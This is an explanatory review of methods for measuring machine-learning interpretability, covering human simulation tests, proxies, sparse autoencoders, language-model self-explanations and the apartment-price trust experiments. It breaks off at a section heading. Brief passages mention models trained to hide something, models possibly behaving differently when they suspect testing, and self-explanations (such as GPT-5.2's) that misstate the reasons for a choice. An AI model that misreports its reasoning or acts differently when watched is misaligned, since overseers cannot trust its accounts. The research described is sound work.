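# Measuring model interpretability: human studies, automatic scores and tests of improvement

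## The three categories and where they come from

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers fitted to data, and a large model may have billions of these numbers. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models to help make decisions about people, and the companies that build language models want to know what happens inside their own systems. Researchers have proposed many methods for making models easier to understand, but they have not agreed on how to measure whether those methods work.

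The usual definitions of interpretability are loose. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain a system to people in terms they can understand. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, define it as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and add that a mathematical definition remains elusive. Both definitions depend on a person's understanding, which makes interpretability hard to measure.

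Take a bank that uses a model to approve or refuse loans. A model that sorts cases into categories is a classifier. One of the simplest kinds is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose the bank's model computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in current job − 4

with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $20,000 and three years in the job scores 8 − 6 + 3 − 4 = 1 and gets the loan. Anyone can check that with a pencil. The bank could also use a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, or a neural network, whose arithmetic nobody could follow by hand. Most people would call the linear model and the tree interpretable and the network not. But is a linear model with forty inputs still interpretable? Is it more so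 than a tree with six levels of questions?

### A property that nobody observes directly

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, call interpretability a latent property, meaning that no one can set or measure it directly. A designer can change the number of inputs or decide whether the screen displays the weights. An experimenter can record how well people predict the model's output or how often they catch its mistakes. Interpretability is supposed to connect these design choices to these outcomes, but different choices may improve some outcomes and worsen others.

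Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. A researcher who uses income alone as a proxy assumes that it reflects socioeconomic status. This underestimates the status of an artist with a fortune but a small income. In interpretability research, a proxy is a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for human understanding, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs a model uses.

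*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (2022) uses the decision tree to distinguish a supposed cause of interpretability, which is a latent property, from an effect of it. Tree depth is a supposed cause because making the tree deeper is supposed to change how interpretable it is. Human response time is an effect. If a neural network replaced the tree, people would presumably need longer to work out its output, and the extra time would reflect a change in interpretability. A supposed cause such as depth is easy to count, but the count cannot show that interpretability changed.

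### The survey's three headings

The division into three kinds of measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 144 papers on finding faults in machine learning systems. Ninety-three of the papers centered on correctness and robustness, and only a few tested interpretability. Zhang and colleagues sorted this interpretability work under three headings, which they did not define.

They put Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy of evaluations under manual assessment, along with an experiment in which Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out how a model's output would change. They put three rather different things under automatic assessment. Cheng and colleagues had a metric that covers up the surroundings of an object in a picture to check whether the model has learned the object itself. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretability, proposed judging a model by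 the family of algorithms it belongs to, with linear models and decision trees among the good ones. Zhou and colleagues used metamorphic relations, which are rules about how an output should change when the input changes in a known way. For example, if an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, an approval should not become a refusal. Only Cheng's metric is a computed score in the ordinary sense. Molnar's proposal judges whole families of algorithms, and Zhou's relations help users understand a system but don't measure how well they understand it. The last category, methods for improving interpretability, contains only Chen and colleagues' work on converting the scores of medical classifiers into probabilities of disease.

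The three categories are rough, but they are worth keeping with firmer definitions. Manual assessment measures interpretability by what people do or say when they see a model or an explanation. An explanation here is anything that accounts for a model's behavior to a reader, such as weights, a heatmap, a rule, an example or a sentence. Automatic assessment computes a quantity without asking people each time. Improvement-based assessment tests whether a change meant to make a model more interpretable did so, and how much it worsened the model in other ways.

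Zhang and colleagues also wrote that manual assessment was "currently the primary approach". Later counts suggest that this was not true of the wider field. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 used terms that suggested a test with people, and 128 (0.7%) had run one. The figure is probably too low, because their published search string for titles and abstracts includes phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". They also cite an earlier review of about 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five tested with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. In many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, participants answered little more than a yes-or-no question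 about whether they found the method explainable.

According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), researchers often regard user studies as the gold standard, but these studies are expensive, prone to bias and hard to scale or compare.

### An older taxonomy that cuts differently

Two years before the survey, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close each comes to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the system do their real task with it. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* gives the example of software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would test in their own work. For the loan model, the bank's credit officers might review actual applications with and without the explanation, and the experimenter would count the wrongful refusals they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want such studies to include a demanding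 comparison with how much an explanation written by a person helps someone else do the same task.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. In the simplest version, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A participant who sees the bank's formula and the applicant above should answer "approve". In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and its output, then predict what the model will do when the input changes. If the same applicant's debts rise to $30,000, the score falls to −2, so the participant should answer "refuse". Doshi-Velez and Kim phrase this test in reverse, asking what would have to change for the model to give a desired output, but they allow for variants.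 A model's simulatability is how well people do on such simulation tests.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for interpretability and computes it. For example, a loan model might have three inputs, or a decision tree might be four levels deep. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property is associated with understanding. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

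Application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation are therefore manual assessment, and functionally-grounded evaluation is automatic assessment. Zhang and colleagues describe all three under their manual heading, even though they note there that functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human experiments. They seem to have kept the taxonomy together and placed it under the heading that fits most of its categories. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, use "functionally-grounded evaluation" to mean evaluation without user studies, which fits the automatic heading.

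Improvement-based assessment has no counterpart in the older taxonomy because it refers to a question (did the model get better?), while "manual" and "automatic" refer to ways of measuring. Suppose the bank's model once had twelve inputs and an engineer has cut it to three. To claim an improvement, the engineer still needs a manual or automatic measure. One option is to run forward simulation on both versions and compare how often people predict correctly. The other is to count inputs, but the new model is certain to score better because it was designed to have fewer. Doshi-Velez and Kim list claims that a method is sparser than its competitors among their examples of functionally-grounded work, and note that such claims assume someone has tested with people whether sparsity is the right goal. The engineer must also report each version's accuracy, since the simpler model may approve the wrong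 people more often.

None of this shows whether an explanation is true. Ward distinguishes explanations that satisfy the people who receive them from faithful ones, which accurately reflect what the model computes. A bank could tell every refused applicant "your debts are too high", and the applicants might find that clear even if the model had relied on how long they had been in their jobs. Asking people which explanation they prefer will not catch such cases, but forward simulation will catch some of them, since a false account tends to produce wrong predictions.

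### Looking inside a network

For a linear model, the weights can serve as the explanation. A neural network has far too many weights for that, so researchers often study what each of its parts responds to. The network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a channel, which is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input.

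A unit is easy to interpret if it is active for one recognizable thing, such as the word "blue", and quiet otherwise. Many are not like that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review work in which individual neurons often responded strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one answer to this. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large set. If $h$ is the list of $d$ activations at some point in the model, the SAE computes a longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

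$$z = \sigma(W_{in} h + b_{in}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{out}\, z$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and each column of $W_{out}$ is a direction in the space of activations. Such a direction is a feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation. (Statisticians also call a model's inputs "features", which is a different sense of the word.) Training pushes down the quantity

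$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

in which the left-hand term penalizes bad reconstruction and the right-hand one penalizes having much of $z$ switched on at once. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times $d$ as a standard size for $z$ in the middle layers of a language model. One popular design drops the penalty and simply fixes how many features may be active for each input, commonly somewhere between 32 and 150.

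SAE features can be easier to interpret than single neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are not the only way to divide up the same activity. Two SAEs trained independently on one model may learn individual features that do not match. With hundreds of thousands of features to label, nobody can run a human experiment on each, so automatic assessment matters far more here than for the bank's formula.

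### What a score means

Suppose participants in a forward simulation test predict the loan model correctly 85% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would be right 50% of the time, which is the chance level. But if the model approves 80% of applicants, a participant who understands nothing can score 80% by always answering "approve". Both scores are baselines, meaning scores that the same test gives without the thing under study. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation as the share of correct predictions with it minus the share without it. They complain that many claims about the insides of networks lack a baseline, and they recommend single neurons and random directions among the baselines to use.

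Many automatic scores are correlations, numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that the two follow a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. A high correlation does not show that predicted activations are the right size, because predictions that are all twice the real values still correlate perfectly with them.

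Any of these scores can have low reliability or low validity. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish the two with borrowed questions: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Their example of poor reliability is a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Their example of poor validity is American health programs that used patients' past costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Patients with less access to care had lower costs at the same level of need, so the proxy consistently understated their needs. Averaging many measurements reduces random error, like that in the teacher's ratings, but not systematic error, like that in the health programs. On that basis, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

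Reliability is necessary for a measure to be valid, but it is not sufficient. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats this standard rule of psychological testing. The depth of a decision tree, for example, is a perfectly reliable measure because everyone who measures a given tree gets the same number. But a tree three levels deep can have anywhere from four to eight outcomes, and depth gives all such trees the same score. Finding out whether people can follow them equally easily requires testing people.

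A natural way to check a proxy is to see whether it correlates with another measure of understanding. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can give a false sense of security, because the two may share a fault. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) raises the same objection to studies that check a simplified task against a supposedly more realistic one, because in a laboratory the realistic task is usually a stand-in too, so the study shows only whether one proxy predicts another. The paper instead uses artificial datasets on which one model is, by design, easier to understand than another, and tests which measures can tell the two apart. This check works only if the designers are right about which model is easier, an assumption the paper supports with qualitative studies of people.

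## Asking people to predict a model's output

Researchers use simulation tests for two purposes. Some tests compare kinds of model, to find out whether people can follow a decision tree more easily than a neural network. Others measure whether an explanation helps people predict what a single model will do. Testing explanations is harder, because people can often predict a model's output fairly well without an explanation.

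### Three models worked out by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, ran the 1,000-person experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite under Friedler's name. They wanted to test the common belief that people can follow decision trees and logistic regressions but not neural networks. A logistic regression is a linear model with an extra step that converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If the bank's formula were a logistic regression, the applicant with a score of 1 would get $1/(1 + 2.7^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and a result above 0.5 would count as a yes.

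Each participant worked through one model of each kind, in random order. The decision tree was a flowchart. The logistic regression was a worksheet with blanks, where participants multiplied each input by the number beside it, wrote down the result, and then added up the column. For the neural network, they filled in the same worksheet once for every neuron, with a page for each layer. The network had only three neurons in a hidden layer. All the models were trained on made-up data with inputs called a, b, c and so on, so nobody could get the answer from knowing about loans or medicine.

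Participants first computed the output for one input, which is forward simulation with the whole model as the explanation. They then answered a "what if" question, a form of counterfactual simulation, in which one of the input values changed and they had to give the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that half the correct answers were yes and the change flipped the output half the time. Random guessing would therefore score 50% on either question, and repeating the first answer would score 50% on the second. They dropped 70 people who failed a simple addition question or admitted they had not fully tried, which left 930.

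| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Only the network's result of 499 was too close to half to distinguish from guessing. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people beat chance on both tasks ("locally" because the tasks concern one input and small changes to it). The tree and the logistic regression meet this standard and the network does not, as most researchers would have expected.

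But with 930 people taking the test, even a small advantage over chance can be statistically significant. If everyone who could not follow the calculation guessed, a score of 60% means that only about 20% of people could follow the network's calculation, compared with 27% for the logistic regression and 54% for the tree. The researchers found no significant difference between the network and the logistic regression, and suggest that this may be because their worksheets were so similar.

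The "what if" scores also depend on how people did on the first task. Of the 556 people who ran the network correctly, 337 (61%) also got the changed input right, compared with 162 (43%) of the 374 who ran it incorrectly. The tree and the logistic regression show similar gaps. A likely reason, at least for the two worksheets, is that any mistake in the first calculation was still on the screen when the second question appeared, so the network's overall score of 54% partly measures people's arithmetic.

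Someone can also fill in every blank correctly without knowing why the model weighs its inputs as it does. Slack and colleagues accept this and treat their tasks as a minimum requirement for calling a model interpretable. They give the example of a defense attorney who may need to check that a model's risk score for a client is correct and argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different. The time people need for the tasks also matters, and some participants spent more than 30 minutes on the network.

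### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy, the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. At each branch point of a decision tree, the program performs three operations: it looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the tree, and makes a comparison to choose a branch. It performs two more at the end. In their example tree, an input that passes through five branch points takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32. Tree depth would give both inputs the same score because they use the same tree.

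Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate as the number of operations increased. Time did increase with the number of operations for all three kinds of model. Accuracy clearly fell for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks.

That may be because the counts for these models covered a narrower range. The counts for the logistic regressions and the networks also did not overlap, so any difference between them could come from the number of operations or the type of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but they never saw a tree or a logistic regression of that size. On this evidence, operation count is a reasonable proxy for comparing inputs to a decision tree, but not yet for comparing a tree with a network.

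Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity matter. They used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a suggested one fit the rules, or judge whether changing one fact would change whether it fit. Across six experiments, the researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and how many new concepts participants had to learn.

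Complexity mainly slowed people down. Extra concepts added up to about 20 seconds to an answer and longer rules about 10, while repeated conditions made little difference. People also took longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out inside the rules each time, which surprised the researchers. None of these variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate on questions about a change than on plain prediction.

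Complexity lowered accuracy for Slack's trees but not for these rules. Lage and colleagues think it affected response time instead because they had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They also analyzed only people who had passed practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 they recruited. People who can do a task and have been told to get it right will usually slow down before they make more mistakes. If a study records only accuracy, researchers could easily conclude that complexity does no harm.

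### Testing whether an explanation helps

In both experiments, people could see the whole model or the full set of rules. That is impossible with a large neural network, so researchers produce explanations of its individual predictions instead. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's output. They used two neural networks. One labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular data (rows of facts about people) to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year.

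Their design compares the same people before and after they see explanations. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, put them away, and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. The change in accuracy between rounds estimates how much the explanations helped.

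Hase and Bansal used four controls that earlier studies had not combined. One was to keep the explained examples separate from the test items, because many explanations reveal the answer. For example, one method they tested displays the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees that explanation for a test item can read the model's prediction from it. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the same problem for explanations that state which change would alter a decision, because they often contain the answer when participants are asked what happens after a change.

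In the first round, before they saw any explanation, participants averaged 63% accuracy on the movie reviews and 71% on the income data, a fairly high baseline.

The movie-review network was right 81% of the time, so someone who knew nothing about it could predict its output 81% of the time by correctly judging whether each review was positive. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the data by model correctness, using equal numbers of the network's right and wrong predictions for each label, which reduces that strategy's accuracy to 50%. They also required participants to answer every item. Some explanations are narrow rules that cover few inputs, and if participants could skip the rest, a method could score highly even if its explanations were rarely useful.

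They tested five methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behavior around one input and lists the words or facts with the largest weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the network almost always makes the same prediction. The prototype method uses a network that classifies by similarity to known examples, and it shows the most similar one. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines the other four.

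The researchers collected 2,166 responses from 32 trained undergraduates. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval. It groups the same responses twice, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
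| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | 9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty estimates are clearly above zero: LIME's 11.25 points on tabular data and the prototype method's 9.53 points in counterfactual simulation. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty would pass by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are also very wide. LIME's true effect on tabular data could be anywhere from about 2 points to 20, and most of the methods that showed no clear effect could still add 10 points or more. The experiment was too small to show that these methods don't work, but it does show that their usefulness shouldn't be assumed.

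I would be more cautious than Hase and Bansal about the counterfactual column.

All five of its estimates are positive, but some of the improvement could come from practice, because everyone saw the same items twice and no group repeated the test without explanations. In the forward test, four of the five estimates are close to zero or negative, but participants had to work from memory, and some reported struggling to retain what they had learned.

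Two of the test items show how an explanation can help or fail. The network had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME listed those two as the main positive words, which suggested that the prediction would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six. Another review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave that word as its rule. The edited version used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and participants had no basis for predicting the output.

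### Ratings against results

Asking people to rate an explanation would be much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They then checked whether higher ratings went with more correct predictions in the counterfactual test.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. On the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. The composite explanations were among the highest rated on both kinds of data, but they improved accuracy on the income data by only a third of a point. As Hase and Bansal point out, this does not prove that ratings and helpfulness are unrelated, but a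 researcher who has only ratings cannot assume that they reflect understanding.

Lage and colleagues got a more favorable result, since their participants' ratings of difficulty largely followed response times. But the participants were rating how easy the explanation was to use, which people can probably judge better than whether they have understood a model. The researchers also note that workers on a paid crowdsourcing site may prefer quick tasks because these pay more per hour.

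### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to these self-explanations. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) with a model that is asked whether dolphins swim. It answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader will then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, its explanation has misled the reader, whether or not starfish can swim.

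The 2023 paper measures simulation precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the reader's expectation matches the model's answer. It counts only questions that the explanation allows the reader to answer, and people disagree about which those are. When an explanation relied on comparing lifespans, some annotators thought it was enough to answer whether turtles can outlive sharks, while others objected that it gave neither animal's lifespan. The paper therefore has annotators judge only whether the explanation logically implies an answer. This makes the task clearer, but the measure still leaves out questions the explanation does not cover and has no baseline for how well readers predict without an explanation. Hase and Bansal's controls were meant to solve these two problems, among others.

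In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how OpenAI's GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions, first without an explanation, as a baseline, and then after reading the model's explanation of a related answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations made people much more confident but barely more accurate, which is worse than no effect if they then rely on the model.

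The average result also depended heavily on the mix of follow-up questions the researchers wrote. Without explanations, people predicted correctly 82% of the time when the follow-up only swapped a word such as "all" for "some", but 36% of the time when it overturned an assumption in the original question.

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to language models acting as predictors, and the models seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The difference from people may be partly due to the test format, which apparently let the models decline to guess. But on the questions that people had also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. These results give little reason to use language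 models in place of people, even though they are convenient.

Most of the larger recent studies use them anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether each of two similar patients has heart disease. Five other language models made the predictions. Because a high baseline leaves little room to improve, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

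$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, the normalized gain is 10/40, or 25%. The 18 models had normalized gains between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The explanations therefore helped, and this estimate is more precise than any of the human studies could give, but the predictors were other language models, not people.

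It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from learning about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. The researchers take the remaining advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. Even so, explanations from a model with no access to the one being explained produced most of the gain.

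Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result for step-by-step reasoning. Models answered questions about short passages, and a language model again predicted their answers. Reasoning written by Meta's Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2. Much of the improvement came from help with the passage itself. The study also compared ways of presenting an explanation. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer improved predictions by 16.9 points, while having a language model rewrite such evidence more fluently gave only 1.7.

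*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to tools for examining a model's internals. The researchers began with odd behavior in ordinary conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behavior. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation plus the output of one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, that turn the model's activations into readable descriptions.

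Predictors from both OpenAI and Google did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never linked them. One tool's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases in which the edit mattered. All three tools had done well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. In those tests the hidden subject often stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt mentions it, so a tool can do well at finding it without helping to predict what an ordinary change will do.

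### What prediction leaves out

Better predictions do not show that an explanation is faithful. The swapped explanations in Mayne's study improved predictions even though their writers had no access to the model's reasoning. A faithful explanation may also fail to improve predictions if the follow-up questions don't cover what it describes.

The scores are also averages, so they can be high even when some explanations are misleading. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. A user who had read that explanation would have confidently predicted the same choice with the men and women swapped, but when the researchers swapped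 them, GPT-5.2 swerved.

Long answers are also difficult to test, because nobody can predict a whole paragraph word for word. Limpijankit and colleagues break an explanation into separate points and have people check how many appear in the model's next answer. Between 81% and 89% did for news summaries, but only 51% to 59% did for medical suggestions, and the researchers conclude that the model's medical answers were not consistent with its explanations. However, the language model used to split up the explanations did so correctly only 57% of the time on the medical task, compared with 96% for the summaries, so splitting errors may account for some of the difference.

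Simulation tests cannot cover the questions for which developers most need tools, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Correctly predicting how a model responds to an edited prompt has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about their own test. Success on questions with known answers is some reason to trust a tool on questions that can't be checked, provided that the two kinds are similar enough.

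People can also score perfectly on a simulation test without noticing the model's mistakes. Half of the model's predictions in Hase and Bansal's balanced data were wrong, and a participant could have anticipated all of them while believing that the model was right. A credit officer who can predict the bank's model perfectly may still approve the wrong loans. Researchers need to measure separately whether people catch a model's errors, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did alongside a simulation test in their experiments on apartment prices.

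## The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also know when to rely on it. In four experiments, 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. The researchers recorded how well people could predict the model's price, how closely they followed it, and whether they corrected it when it was badly wrong. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

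### One set of predictions, four presentations

The apartments came from real sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One linear model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

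It values an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet at $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. Another linear model used all eight facts. To keep the models similar, the researchers gave it the same numbers for bathrooms, square footage and the final subtraction, and fitted only the other six coefficients, or weights. Each model explained 82% of the variation in prices.

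The experiment had a two-by-two design. Participants were randomly assigned a model with two or eight inputs, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call a model with visible coefficients "clear". A fifth group had no model, so the researchers could check whether having one helped at all.

Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose ordinary ones for which the two models gave the same rounded price. If the prices had differed, people might have followed one model more closely because its prices looked more plausible, whether or not they understood it. With identical prices, any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation. But everyone could see all eight facts, so people with the two-input model knew facts it didn't use, which gave them a reason to overrule it.

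For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants who were given a model practiced on ten apartments and saw the model's prediction and the real sale price for each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

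### How the outcomes are computed

Let $m$ be the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at that prediction, and $u_a$ the participant's own estimate of the sale price. Then

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

Suppose the model values an apartment at $1.5 million. A participant guesses that the model's valuation will be $1.3 million, then estimates the sale price at $1.2 million. The participant's simulation error is $200,000, and the deviation is $300,000. Simulation error is a version of forward simulation for numerical outputs.

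Whether a small deviation is good depends on the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than people were, so they did well to stay close to it. The researchers chose the last two apartments because the models priced them far too high, and there a large deviation meant that the participant had corrected the error. (It did not mean that the participant knew what had caused it.)

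Both of these apartments have a lot of bathrooms for their size, and the models add $350,000 for each bathroom. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for $649,000. The two-input model valued it at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both models valued it at about $1.5 million. It has no sale price, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a space that small. Participants always saw these apartments last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

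### Easier to predict, harder to correct

As the researchers had expected, people simulated the clear two-input model best. The clear eight-input model was the hardest to simulate, even harder than the versions with hidden coefficients. The largest gap between any two groups' average simulation errors was $129,000.

This advantage did not carry over to people's own estimates. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one. The four groups' average errors in estimating the sale price differed by at most about $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. All four groups estimated prices more accurately than people without a model, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model's price every time.

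*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* reports a similar result from a different prediction task. Interpretability produced no robust increase in trust, while outcome feedback had a larger and more reliable effect. Participants in the first apartment experiment had all seen the model's predictions beside real sale prices during practice, which may be one reason the model's presentation made so little difference to how closely they followed its predictions.

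For the invented apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price less than people who could not. Those with the clear two-input model gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's price. The researchers had not specified a direction for this hypothesis, but they privately expected visible coefficients to help.

For the real two-bathroom apartment, average deviation from the model's price did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the true sale price. Deviation ignores direction, so an estimate above the model's inflated price counts the same as one equally far below it, which may explain some of the discrepancy. People with no model came closest to the true price.

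New York prices are unusual, and people unfamiliar with them might rely on any number they see. The researchers therefore divided the prices by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new participants. The main results held. The models now predicted a price of $150,000 for the invented apartment, and people with the clear two-input model estimated $146,000 on average.

One difference found in the first experiment was no longer significant with the lower prices. People had reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), although they followed both equally. Their stated confidence, like Hase and Bansal's ratings, was a poor predictor of what they did.

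### Estimating the price first

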